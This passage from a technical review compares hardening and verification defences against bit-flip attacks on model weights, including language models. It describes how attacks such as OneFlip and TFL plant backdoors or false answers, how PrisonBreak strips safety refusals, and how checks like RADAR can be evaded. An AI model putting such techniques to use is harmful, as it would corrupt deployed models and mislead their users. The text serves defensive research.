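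Nobody has yet carried out the full attack on physical memory. The maintainers of vLLM declined the patch because they did not consider the scenario plausible in current deployments. That may be a reasonable judgement about priorities, but it means that neither family protects the data by default.

### Attacks that leave accuracy nearly intact

Both families are supposed to protect against changes to the weights, but the changes made by a targeted attack are hard to notice. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, showed that a single bit flip can plant a backdoor in a full-precision model. Their attack, OneFlip, changes one weight in the final layer and pairs it with a trigger pattern that the attacker adds to an image.

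In their example, the flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On a normal image, the signal reaching that weight might be 0.1, so the weight's contribution to the score rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which hardly matters. The trigger raises the signal to 10 and the contribution to 15, which can be enough to make the model output the attacker's chosen class.

Xiang Li and colleagues report that, across four image datasets, OneFlip has an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06%, or about six extra mistakes per 10,000 images. If a classifier is normally right 95% of the time, chance alone moves its score by about 0.2 percentage points between samples of 10,000 images. An operator who monitors accuracy on changing traffic would therefore almost certainly not notice OneFlip. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the idea to quantized models, so quantization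 alone is not a defence.

In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) changed a language model's answers to chosen questions. After four bit flips in an INT8 version of Qwen3-8B, the model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed seven flips and Llama-3.1-8B needed 13. Plausible wrong answers were much easier to plant than arbitrary ones. It took 32 flips to make the 16-bit Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon".

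Guo and colleagues describe the effect on other questions as minor, but their main results don't include scores for the undamaged models. PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a model's safety refusals without targeting particular answers, allows a rough comparison. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the INT8 models scored 61% to 71% after PrisonBreak and 36% to 52% after TFL. An undamaged model would presumably do at least as well as one altered by PrisonBreak, so TFL seems to have lowered each model's score by around 20 points or more. An operator who tested general knowledge might well notice the drop. Mathematics scores held up better, with Qwen3-8B still scoring 81% after TFL.

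TFL also keeps each altered weight within the range already present in its layer, so a search for abnormally large weights would miss it. An exact signature would detect the change because it checks the stored bits. For example, OneFlip changes only one bit, but the SHA-256 hash of the final layer no longer matches.

The signature must cover whichever layer the attack changes. OneFlip and the main version of TFL change only the last layer, but TFL also worked on Qwen3-8B with four bit flips when it could choose bits from anywhere in the model. Checks that rely on the model's answers, such as VerIDeep's, have much the same weakness as accuracy monitoring.

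Hardening gives less certain protection than fingerprint verification. ObfusBFA and Aegis both resisted targeted attacks in their designers' tests, but an attacker may still succeed by learning ObfusBFA's arrangement or by making the extra bit flips that Aegis requires.

### What each defence must keep out of reach

A defence also fails if the attacker can alter the things it relies on, some of which must stay secret as well.

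Binarization and clustering rely on no secrets, so they work just as well against an attacker who knows everything about the model. RREC and ObfusBFA depend heavily on secrecy. RREC's rotations also have to stay unaltered. If they are stored in ordinary memory, an attacker could scramble a weight by changing its rotation, without changing the weight's own bits.

An ordinary SHA-256 check requires a reference hash that nobody can replace, though anyone may read it. With a MAC, even the stored tags can be kept in exposed memory, as long as the key stays secret.

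| Defence | Must stay secret | Must stay unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Binarization, clustering | Nothing | Scale factors and other high-precision parameters |
| RREC | Rotations | Rotations and the code that reverses them |
| ObfusBFA | Random numbers and the rearranged model | Any part where random flips do harm |
| SHA-256 check | Nothing | Reference hash and checking code |
| RADAR | Keys and spacing of the groups | Keys, reference signatures and checking code |
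| MAC check | Key | Key and checking code or circuit |

Attackers can also target the code that checks the fingerprint. A strong hash is useless if a flipped instruction skips the comparison, or if the program stores the result in ordinary memory, where the attacker can change it. Running the check inside a TEE or a dedicated circuit avoids much of this problem. BitShield is designed to protect the check without special hardware by making its calculations depend on its own code, so an attacker has to make more changes.

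Hardened models need correct code too, but they have no separate checker for an attacker to disable. In that respect, the simpler hardening methods require less trust than any form of verification, though their guarantee is weaker.

### Replaced files and malicious originals

Hardening a model against bit flips offers no protection from an attacker who can replace the whole model file, since the replacement need not be hardened. Checking the file against the publisher's signed hashes reveals the swap.

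If the publisher signed a malicious model, the signature will still match. Hardening could make matters slightly worse by protecting a backdoor's weights along with all the others. Finding such a backdoor requires examining what the model has learned rather than checking whether its weights have changed.

In the table, the verification column assumes an exact signature over all the quantized weights, checked repeatedly while the model runs. "Covered" means that the defence makes the attack harder or detects it, but the model may not be able to recover. "Covered only if included" means that the defender has to extend the method to that target or choose a design made for it.

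| Attack | Hardening | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted flips in quantized weights | Covered | Covered |
| Targeted flips in quantized weights | Covered only if included | Covered |
| Flips in biases or normalization weights | Not covered | Covered only if included |
| Changes to scale factors | Not covered | Covered only if included |
| Changes to compiled code or shared libraries | Covered only if included | Covered only if included |
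| Changes to cached attention data | Not covered | Covered only if included |
| Replacement of the whole file | Not covered | Covered |
| Model already malicious when signed | Not covered | Not covered |

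## What each family costs

Protecting a model can add work before deployment, reduce accuracy on clean inputs, slow each inference, and take up storage. Hardening changes the network, so it tends to require retraining and reduce accuracy. Verification usually leaves the network unchanged, so its overhead is mostly the time spent checking, plus a little storage for signatures. Several methods are exceptions. Published figures cover different quantities and different models, so their percentages are rarely directly comparable.

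### Work before deployment

Binarization and clustering both require retraining the network. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining takes a great deal of computation and that the defender may not have access to the training data. That is a serious obstacle for anyone who downloaded a model instead of training it.

Aegis needs less training because the defender freezes the original network and trains only the added classifiers. *Aegis* reports that this is 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the original network. It can take less than a tenth of the original training if the operator accepts an accuracy drop of about 2%.

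Some hardening needs no retraining. ObfusBFA took about 0.2 seconds on average to generate a random arrangement, and Yan and colleagues say the whole process usually takes a few seconds. If the operator repeats it every ten minutes, as they suggest, and each run takes three seconds, it occupies 0.5% of the time. A second copy of the model could answer requests during those seconds.

Lu and colleagues also avoid retraining, by storing some weights in unary form, where the number of ones gives the value. For example, 11110000 means 4, and flipping any one bit changes the value by only one step. But an 8-bit weight needs 255 bits in full unary, about 32 times the usual space, so the team encodes only the most sensitive weights and drops the zeros that carry no information. The encoding and a step that repairs weights after a failed check together add less than 3% to memory. The team designed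 the method for chips that compute with light, some of which already use unary values. An ordinary processor would have to convert the weights back before using them.

Verification needs little preparation if the signature is a plain hash, since the defender only has to read the weights once. DeepDyve needs much more, because the defender has to train several small checkers and choose between them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories, the DeepDyve paper tried only five sizes of checker because each took so much training. To embed a signature in the weights, DeepAttest needs further training, and SILK takes about twice as long as ordinary GPTQ quantization.

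### Accuracy on clean inputs

To argue for its own defence, *ObfusBFA* cites accuracy losses of about 4.1 percentage points for binarization-aware training, 2.9 for RA-BNN and 1.2 for Aegis. These figures match the averages of eight tests in *Aegis*, which tried two networks on four image datasets. *Aegis* therefore tested its own defence as well as the two competing ones.

The accuracy loss also varies widely around these averages. Binarization lowered accuracy by 1.26 points for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and by 11.16 points for a ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet. The ResNet-32 started at 54.58%, so it lost about a fifth of its correct answers.

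The original paper, *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021), reports different figures. Binarizing both weights and signals cut a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 82.33%. Adding channels during training raised it to 90.18%, compared with 91.71% for the 8-bit version. On the harder ImageNet, a ResNet-18 fell from 69.1% to 60.9% even with the extra channels.

The table compares the losses in percentage points. The last two columns come from Rakin and colleagues.

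| Defence | Average cited for ObfusBFA | Range over the eight tests | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarization-aware training | 4.1 | 1.26 to 11.16 | 2.7 | Not given |
| RA-BNN | 2.9 | 1.19 to 6.31 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Aegis | 1.2 | 0.28 to 1.96 | Not given | Not given |

Even the 2.7-point loss from binary weights depends on the baseline. Rakin and colleagues list the 8-bit ResNet-20 at 91.71% in one comparison and 92.7% in another, and the higher baseline would make the loss 3.7 points. Aegis appears to lose less accuracy than the binary methods, because it did better in all eight tests on the same networks. But none of those tests used the full ImageNet, where RA-BNN lost the most accuracy.

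In the ResNet-20 comparison, piecewise clustering lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and weight reconstruction lowered it by 2.9. Clustering raised the number of flips an untargeted attack needed from 20 to 42, only about a twofold increase, compared with 19.3-fold in the earlier work. Increasing the network's capacity 16-fold raised the number of flips to 49 and also raised accuracy, to 93.7%. Hardening can improve accuracy, then, if the operator can run a much larger model.

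ObfusBFA had almost no effect on accuracy, changing it by between −0.02 and +0.01 points on five networks. Yan and colleagues list a gain of 0.03 points for RREC, taken from published results. A separate signature doesn't change accuracy, and SILK's embedded checks reduce it very little.

Most of these figures come from small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a large language model would lose if binarized.

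### Time per inference

Yan and colleagues also cite DeepDyve's 9.1% computing overhead as evidence that checking a model while it runs is too slow for some uses. That figure is the increase in arithmetic operations for a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10. Running time could increase by a different amount, because a small checker may use a processor less efficiently than a large network.

The overhead also varies widely between tasks. The table gives Yu Li and colleagues' results before they merged any classes, with the total split into its two parts.

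| Dataset and main network | Running the checker | Repeating the main network | Total extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 1.43% | 1.25% | 2.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 0.80% | 8.38% | 9.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 3.30% | 24.18% | 27.48% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-101 | 16.10% | 20.81% | 36.91% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the added time comes from running about one image in 12 through the network again, which roughly doubles the time for those images. A car with a strict time limit would have to allow for that delay on every image, even though the average increase is only 9%.

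Merging classes reduced the CIFAR-10 overhead to 6.88% when the team gave some mistakes less weight than others, but only to 9.11% when it weighted all mistakes equally. Yan and colleagues round the second figure to 9.1%.

Hardening can also slow a model down. In Yan and colleagues' comparison on a ResNet-20, ObfusBFA added 6.6% to running time and RREC 5.8%. Two methods that shuffle the order of a network's channels, DeepShuffle and HammerDodger, added 2.5% and 0.8%. Some of these figures come from the methods' own papers, so the test machines probably differed. Elsewhere, Yan and colleagues put ObfusBFA's average overhead below 1%, but the 6.6% falls within the 5.2% to 7.3% they measured under larger attacks.

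This weakens their argument that verification is too slow. DeepDyve and NeuroPots, which they say adds 9.7% overhead, are slow examples. SILK added 0.41% in simulation, although it needs a special circuit. BitShield added an average of 2.47% in its designers' tests, but Yan and colleagues measured 8.22% on a compiled ResNet-50.

Small differences in running time can also be measurement noise. When ObfusBFA inserted instructions that do nothing into a shared library, the measured results ranged from 13.2% faster to 5.0% slower. Yan and colleagues averaged only ten runs for each result. The changes may partly reflect how the instructions lined up in memory, but a defence that only adds work is unlikely to make a program 13% faster in general.

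Aegis is the clearest exception because it usually makes inference faster, by letting some inputs exit early and skip the later layers. On two small computers, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, average inference time was 46.1% to 59.4% of the original.

### Storage

Binary weights take one-eighth as much space as INT8 weights. RA-BNN adds channels, which offsets some of that saving, but its three CIFAR-10 networks were still 26% to 90% of the size of their 8-bit versions. Aegis makes models larger by adding classifiers, which increased a VGG-16 from 58.3 MB to 65.6 MB (12.5%) and more than tripled a small ResNet-32, from 1.9 MB to 6.1 MB.

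The storage needed for signatures depends mostly on how much data each one covers. RADAR stores a two-bit signature for each group of weights, which adds 3.1% to the size of an INT8 model with groups of 8 and 0.05% with groups of 512.

A language model with 7 billion INT8 weights takes up 7 GB. Dividing the weights into groups of 512 gives about 13.7 million groups. With two bits per group, the signatures take up 3.4 MB.

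A cryptographic check of the same model could store a 16-byte tag for every 16 KiB (16,384 bytes) of weights. The tags, about 427,000 in all, would take up 6.8 MB (0.1% of the model), 3.4 MB more than the two-bit signatures. An attacker without the key would have about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a tag, whereas altered weights would match a two-bit signature one time in four if the signature behaved randomly.

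With the larger blocks, the operator has more to reload when a tag fails, because the failure shows only that something changed within 16,384 weights. But the tags, unlike RADAR's 3.4 MB of signatures, do not take up protected memory.

The tags take up a lot of storage only when the blocks are very small. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes would add 875 MB to the same 7 GB model. One SHA-256 hash of the whole model takes only 32 bytes, but the operator has to read all 7 GB to check it.

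### How often to check

If the 7 GB model sits in memory that delivers 1 TB per second, reading all the weights takes 7 milliseconds. Checking them every 60 seconds therefore uses about 0.012% of the memory's bandwidth (0.007/60). A bit that flips at a random moment goes undetected for 30 seconds on average.

In general, if a full check takes time *t* and a new one starts every *T* seconds, then

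overhead = *t*/*T* and mean exposure = *T*/2.

The overhead formula assumes that the model cannot use the memory during a check. *t* is 7 milliseconds only if the processor can hash data as fast as it reads them from memory. If it can hash only 10 GB per second, *t* rises to 0.7 seconds and the overhead to about 1.2%.

The exposure formula assumes that the flip happens at a random moment, that it persists, and that the next check detects it. It leaves out the time the check takes, which is short here. An attacker who knew the schedule could flip a bit just after a check and go undetected for nearly the full 60 seconds.

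The table shows the effect of checking more often. A model that serves one request at a time must read all its weights about once for each token (a word or word fragment), so at 7 milliseconds per read it can produce at most about 143 tokens per second.

| Time between checks | Overhead | Mean exposure | Tokens produced in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.012% | 30 seconds | About 4,300 |
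| 10 seconds | 0.07% | 5 seconds | About 700 |
| 1 second | 0.7% | 0.5 seconds | About 70 |
| 0.1 seconds | 7% | 0.05 seconds | About 7 |

Checking every second therefore adds little overhead if the hash is fast enough. Checking before every token roughly doubles memory reads, because the system must read the weights once to check them and again to use them. This lowers the maximum speed to about 71 tokens per second. Even then, a bit could flip between the two reads.

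The check adds proportionally less time on a busy server, where one read of the weights can serve many requests. If the calculations for a large batch take 28 milliseconds per step, a 7-millisecond check adds 25% instead of 100%. A chip that checks the weights as they arrive from memory avoids the second read. With the 16-byte tags above, it would read only 0.1% more data.

Another way to shorten each check is to read only a few random layers, as AttestLLM does. If each check has a probability *p* of detecting the change, the mean exposure becomes

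*T*(1/*p* − 1/2),

because the first check comes after *T*/2 on average and every miss adds another *T*. With four layers out of 32, *p* is 1/8. If the layers are equal in size, the operator can run this check every 7.5 seconds for the same total cost as a full check every 60 seconds. The mean exposure is then about 56 seconds, nearly twice as long as with full checks.

Checking the layers in a fixed rotation would bring the mean back to 30 seconds, but an attacker could predict which layers come next.

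### Costs by method

The accuracy figures for hardening are for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, except Aegis's, which is for a ResNet-32. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | One-time work | Accuracy on clean inputs | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarization-aware training | Retraining | −2.7 points | – | One-eighth for each binary layer |
| Piecewise clustering | Retraining | −1.7 points | No added step | Unchanged |
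| Weight reconstruction | – | −2.9 points | – | – |
| RA-BNN | Two-stage training | −1.5 points | – | 26% to 90% of the 8-bit model |
| RREC | Scrambling the weights | +0.03 points | +5.8% | Rotations |
| ObfusBFA | Seconds, repeated regularly | +0.01 points | +6.6% | Dummy weights |
| Output code matching | Retraining | – | – | – |
| Aegis | Training extra classifiers | −1.3 points | About half the original | +12.5% on VGG-16, more than triple on ResNet-32 |
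| RADAR | Computing sums | Unchanged | A sum over each group as it loads | 0.05% to 3.1% |
| HASHTAG | Ranking and hashing layers | Unchanged | Reading the chosen layers | 1 byte per hashed layer |
| VerIDeep | New test images after each update | Unchanged | A few queries per check | Test images and answers |
| DeepDyve | Training checkers | Unchanged | 2.7% to 36.9% more operations | A second, smaller network |
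| DeepAttest | Further training | Little or no loss | Reading the marked layers | Fingerprint and secret values |
| Repeated SHA-256 check | Hashing the model once | Unchanged | *t*/*T* | 32 bytes |
| MACs checked on loading | Computing tags | Unchanged | 0.25% to 1.95% in SILK's tests | 0.1% to 12.5% |
| SILK | About twice GPTQ's time | Perplexity up by less than 0.4% | +0.41% | 0.2% |
| BitShield | Recompiling and calibration | Unchanged | 2.47% on average | – |

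## How protected language models fare after bits have flipped

Researchers tested most of the defences above on small image classifiers, each team under its own conditions. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) compared verification and hardening on the same language models under the same attacks. For verification they used RADAR, which zeroes any group of weights whose two-bit signature changes. For hardening they used three methods, including their own, Rotated Robustness (RoR).

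A few flipped bits can ruin an unprotected language model. In *AttentionBreaker*, Das and colleagues (2025) flipped three bits in an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.3% to 0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the damaged model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

### Large activations make some weights dangerous

Each layer of a language model multiplies its incoming activations by weights and adds up the products. If a bit flip changes a weight by Δ*w*, the output changes by *x* × Δ*w*, where *x* is the activation that the weight multiplies. The damage therefore depends on both the activation and which bit flipped.

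Liu and Chen flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, in 100 trials. The model withstood the flips in most trials but collapsed in about 5%, and in one case its perplexity rose from about 30 to 1,808. They traced two of the worst failures to different bits, but both bits belonged to weights that multiply the same channel. Activations on that channel reached about 6, while most other activations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Most language models have a few channels with far larger activations than the rest.

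In the earlier INT8 example, flipping a top bit changed a weight by 1.28. If that weight is multiplied by an activation of 0.2, the output changes by about 0.26. If the activation is 6, it changes by 7.68, which can be enough to disrupt every later layer.

Larger models showed the same pattern. Flipping one bit in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000, and flipping one in Llama-2-7B raised it from 5.18 to 21,800. Both flips hit weights on the channel with the largest activations in the layer. Liu and Chen chose these cases by hand, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't prove that every fatal flip works this way.

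### Spreading the activation out

RoR rotates the activations and the weights together, so that the large activation no longer falls on one weight. In symbols,

*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*),

where *X* holds the activations, *W* the weights, and *Q* is a rotation. The two rotations cancel, so the layer's output stays the same.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 6 and 0, and the matching weights are 0.05 and 0.03. The output is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees turns the activations into 4.24 and 4.24 and the weights into 0.014 and 0.057. The output is still 0.30, but a bit flip that changes either weight by 1.28 now changes the output by 5.43. Before the rotation, the same change to the first weight would have changed the output by 7.68.

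Spreading an activation over more dimensions reduces it further, by a factor of the square root of the number of dimensions. Over 1,024 dimensions, an activation of 6 becomes 6/32, or about 0.19, in each. The channel then contributes 0.19 × 1.28 = 0.24 to the error from a flip. The total error can exceed 0.24 because other channels are spread out too, and their contributions can add up in the same place.

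Rotation also has a drawback, which the two-weight example shows. Before the rotation, a flip in the second weight did no harm because its activation was 0, but afterwards it does as much harm as a flip in the first. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so the average squared error from a randomly placed flip of a given size stays the same. Rotation replaces a rare catastrophic error with a moderate error wherever the flip lands, so it suits a model that can tolerate many small errors but not one large one.

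The rotation comes from *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), a compression method that stores activations as well as weights in 4 bits. Large activations make this difficult because they stretch the scale that all the others share, so QuaRot uses a rotation to spread each channel evenly across all the channels. Llama-2-70B kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy when compressed to 4 bits this way. QuaRot was not designed as a defence, but Liu and Chen adapted it to INT8 weights for their comparison.

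RoR spreads some channels more than others. The defender runs 128 passages of text through the model and records the largest activation on each channel. RoR then mixes channels in pairs, much as in the two-weight example, and each further round doubles the number of dimensions a channel reaches. Channels with large activations get the most rounds, and the rest get fewer to save time. The defender rotates and quantizes the weights once, in advance and without retraining, and the server rotates the activations as the model runs.

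The third form of hardening, Forget and Rewire (FaR), splits up important connections. It looks for neurons whose activations are close to zero and reuses their connections (Nazari, Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues, 2024). Suppose an activation of 6 is multiplied by a weight of 0.05, giving 0.30. FaR copies the weight to an idle connection and sends an activation of 3 through each, so the output is still 0.30. A bit flip that changes one copy of the weight by 1.28 now changes the output by 3.84 instead of 7.68.

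In the FaR paper's own tests, on vision transformers and a BERT text model, an attacker who knew the full configuration needed 1.68 times as many flips. Choosing the connections took between 9 and 237 hours, depending on the model.

### Flips chosen by a search

Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search on eight models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They repeated the search on each protected version, using its own weights and gradients, so the attack did not depend on flips that worked only against the unprotected model. They counted a model as failed once its perplexity on Wikipedia text passed 100, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 100 equally likely continuations.

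| Protection | Flips before perplexity passed 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 46 at most |
| RADAR | 100 at most |
| QuaRot | 40, 43 and 80 on the three smallest models, more than 100 on the other five |
| RoR | 79 and 99 on two small models, more than 100 on the other six |

Both rotation methods clearly did better than the rest. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B with RoR still scored 71.5% on part of MMLU and 84% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With QuaRot it scored 71.25% and 85%. The one-point difference on PIQA is well within the margin of error, which is roughly 7 points with only 100 questions.

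Another experiment by Liu and Chen supports the explanation that large activations are responsible. They kept the amount of mixing the same but chose at random which channels received it. With random selection, Llama-2-7B's perplexity reached 181,000 after 100 flips, compared with 5.31 when the channels with the largest activations received the most mixing.

RoR's advantage over QuaRot is less certain. It appears only on the three smallest models, for which Liu and Chen use a heavier setting. They chose that setting after running the same attack at three settings. With the lighter setting they use for larger models, SmolLM2-360M failed between 30 and 50 flips, about the same as with QuaRot. An operator who already rotates a model to compress it may therefore have most of RoR's protection.

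Nazari and colleagues reported their main results for FaR with 10% to 15% of each layer's parameters rewired. Liu and Chen rewired only 0.05%, to limit the loss of speed and accuracy on much larger models. Rewiring more parameters would probably have made the models resist more flips, but it would also have slowed them further, and FaR was already the slowest method for processing prompts.

### Flips at random

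The second test flipped each bit in the main weight layers of four models with a probability of 3 in 10,000, and ran 1,000 trials on each model. Each trial flipped about 860,000 bits in the smallest model and 15.7 million in the largest. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the most fragile of the four when unprotected.

| Protection | Trials that failed | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
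| None | 3.4% | 32,500 |
| FaR | 0% | 11.38 |
| RADAR | 100% | 299,000 |
| QuaRot | 0% | 8.39 |
| RoR | 0% | 8.43 |

RADAR failed in every trial on all four models. The models did far worse with it than without it because it sets a whole group of weights to zero when the group's signature changes. Each group held 512 weights, and at this rate of bit flips about 14% of groups would contain at least one flipped top bit. Flips in lower bits would also change some signatures. RADAR would therefore have set at least one weight in seven to zero, mostly to remove errors that the model could have tolerated.

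This result is a poor test of verification in general. A rate of 3 in 10,000 is 2.4 million flips per gigabyte, about six times the highest rate reported for GPUThor. With so many flips, RADAR or any ordinary hash would almost certainly raise an alarm at once. An operator who then reloaded the model or replaced the faulty memory would have avoided the collapse. Liu and Chen caution that the result does not measure how well RADAR detects changes.

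The evidence for hardening is also weaker on the other three models. Without protection they failed in only 0.1% or 0.2% of trials (one or two in 1,000), so the absence of failures with RoR could easily be luck. The highest perplexities are more informative. Llama-2-7B's perplexity reached 934 without protection but only 6.36 with RoR.

### Attackers who know the defence

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the whole defence, including its settings. They took three single-bit flips that broke unprotected models and calculated how many bits the attacker would have to change in each protected version to produce the same error.

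| Protection | OPT-125M | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FaR | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| RADAR | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| QuaRot | 2,714 | 12,341 | 12,264 |
| RoR | 1,906 | 6,133 | 12,197 |

Rotation makes the error hard to reproduce because changing one original weight corresponds to small changes in hundreds or thousands of rotated weights. QuaRot required more changes than RoR on all three models, probably because it spreads every channel as widely as possible.

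These numbers count the flips needed to reproduce one particular error, but an attacker could break the model with any other fatal set of flips. On OPT-125M, reproducing the original error through RoR takes 1,906 flips, but progressive bit search ruined the same protected model with 79. An earlier version of *Rotated Robustness* claimed that causing a collapse required more than 17,000 flips. The later version omits that claim and states that its figures are not a lower bound for all attacks.

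Two bit flips can evade RADAR if they cancel each other out within one group of weights. To place them, the attacker must know the secret key and the spacing of the groups, which Jingtao Li and colleagues assumed attackers would not learn. A SHA-256 check doesn't depend on such secrets.

### Accuracy and speed

In exact arithmetic, a rotation does not change the model's answers. Rounding the rotated weights to INT8 can change them, though the effect appears to be small. With RoR, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.20 after 30 searched flips, compared with 5.18 for the undamaged, unprotected model, so the rotation and the flips together raised perplexity by only 0.02.

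Liu and Chen measured speed on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre accelerator, with eight requests at a time. The table shows the increases for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Protection | Reading the prompt | Producing each token | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaR | 433.6% | 117.8% | 1.4% |
| RADAR | 4.4% | 123.0% | 0.05% |
| QuaRot | 22.7% | 5.6% | 0.02% |
| RoR | 6.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Across four models, RoR increased the time to process a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate each token by 0.5% to 9.8%. QuaRot processed prompts more slowly than RoR on every model, partly because it mixes all channels fully.

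In the main comparison of FaR's original tests, the increase was at most 2.5%, but the models were much smaller. Nazari and colleagues warned that models with billions of parameters would need an optimized software library. *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues, 2025) later acknowledged that FaR has "non-negligible performance and memory overheads" and proposed special hardware for it.

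RADAR's slowdown also depends heavily on how the server runs the check. Jingtao Li and colleagues reported increases in running time of 1.83% on ResNet-18 and 5.27% on ResNet-20, using a simulated processor that added up the weights as they arrived from memory. Liu and Chen's version runs as separate software that reads the weights before the model uses them, and this extra read roughly doubles the time per token.

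### What the comparison leaves out

Liu and Chen allowed flips only in the INT8 weights of the main layers. They excluded scale factors, normalization weights and embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers), although other attacks have exploited some of these. They also excluded the data that RoR stores, such as the order of the channels. A flipped bit in the channel order could send an activation to the wrong weight.

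RoR cannot protect normalization weights, because rescaling each channel and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then rescaling. QuaRot's original design multiplies the normalization weights into the neighbouring layers, which leaves no separate values for an attacker to flip. QuaRot still has scale factors, however, so some of the most concentrated targets remain.

Every attack in the comparison aimed to ruin the model as a whole. RoR might not do as well against a backdoor, because it finds the large activations by running ordinary text, and a trigger such as OneFlip's creates a large activation that ordinary inputs do not produce. If that activation falls on a channel that RoR has barely mixed, most of its effect could survive. QuaRot should be less sensitive to such triggers because it mixes every channel, but neither method has results against this kind of attack.

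Liu and Chen designed RoR, ran all the tests, and wrote their own GPU versions of the competing methods. They left out the strongest form of verification, which is to check the weights with a cryptographic hash and reload them if the check fails. They also left out FlipGuard, a hardening method from *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) that protects exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to correct errors. FlipGuard's published results are for BERT and GPT-2, and INT8 weights have no exponent bits to protect.

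The comparison is therefore good evidence that rotation helps language models withstand bit flips in their quantized weights. It is much weaker evidence about verification, because RADAR's poor results depend so much on zeroing.

### Zero, reload or stop

Jingtao Li and colleagues chose to zero the suspect groups of weights after an alarm because the three alternatives they list may cause long delays. The system could instead stop making decisions, wait for a clean copy of the weights, or hand over to a second system.

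Zeroing keeps the model running and needs no clean copy. On ResNet-18, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to 10 flips, but accuracy stayed 3 to 9 points below normal. That loss might be tolerable for a while in a photo-sorting application.

RADAR worked less well on language models. A hundred flips can make it zero at most 51,200 weights, less than 0.001% of a 7-billion-parameter model, yet perplexity still passed 100 in every model tested. Some of the damage probably came from flips that RADAR missed. Zeroing may also have removed weights the model needed, and an attacker can exploit this by flipping one bit to make RADAR zero 512 weights. More flips did not always do more damage, because an extra flip could change which groups of weights RADAR detected and zeroed.

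Reloading the weights from a clean copy restores full accuracy if the attacker cannot reach that copy. A 7 GB model takes 2 seconds to read from a drive at 3.5 GB per second. If the signature covers small blocks, the system can replace only the block that failed, which takes far less time. The server should also discard any cached attention data computed with the altered weights, since reloading does not repair it. Answers already sent to users may still be wrong.

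The difference in downtime between reloading the model and stopping it grows when attacks repeat. If an attacker triggers one alarm an hour, about as often as GPUThor caused an uncorrectable memory error, a 2-second reload after each alarm makes the model unavailable 0.06% of the time. Stopping the model after each alarm for an engineer to check it for half an hour makes it unavailable half the time. But reloading into the same memory leaves the same weak cells in place, so an operator who sees repeated alarms should move the model to another machine.

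| Response | Accuracy afterwards | Availability | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the suspect weights | Partly restored on image classifiers, often poor on language models | No interruption | A signature that locates the change |
| Reload | Fully restored | A short pause | A clean copy out of the attacker's reach |
| Hand over to a second system | That of the second system | Little or no interruption | A second system kept ready |
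| Stop | No further answers, so no further wrong ones | None until someone restarts it | Only the alarm |

For most language-model servers, reloading is the best default, because a clean copy is usually available and the pause is short. Stopping makes more sense where a wrong answer is worse than none, as in a system that approves payments. A car's control system cannot stop while the car is moving, so it needs a second system or, failing that, zeroing. *BitFlipScope* (2025) aims to repair language models more precisely by locating flipped bits and recovering from them.

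### Damage without an alarm

All of these responses depend on an alarm, which hardening alone does not provide. A hardened model keeps giving plausible answers while flipped bits accumulate, whereas an unprotected model whose perplexity jumps into the thousands produces obvious nonsense, so users complain and the operator reloads it.

The table shows the perplexity of models protected with RoR as bit flips found by search accumulate. The first column of figures shows the perplexity of the undamaged model without protection, where Liu and Chen report it.

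| Model | Undamaged | 30 flips | 50 flips | 75 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 42.35 | 64.84 | 93.92 | 139.35 |
| SmolLM2-360M | – | 11.07 | 11.07 | 11.09 | 32.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 5.20 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 6.25 | 6.35 | 6.57 | 6.84 |

OPT-125M had become much worse at predicting text long before its perplexity crossed the failure threshold of 100, so a model recorded as "no failure" in these tests can still be considerably damaged. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose by about 12% over 100 flips. An operator would struggle to notice that rise in ordinary use, because perplexity varies more than this between kinds of text.

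Monitoring perplexity on a fixed set of test passages would reveal the slow decline in OPT-125M but would give little warning for SmolLM2-360M, whose perplexity barely changed between 30 and 75 flips and then tripled over the next 25.

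## Methods that combine the two, and how to choose

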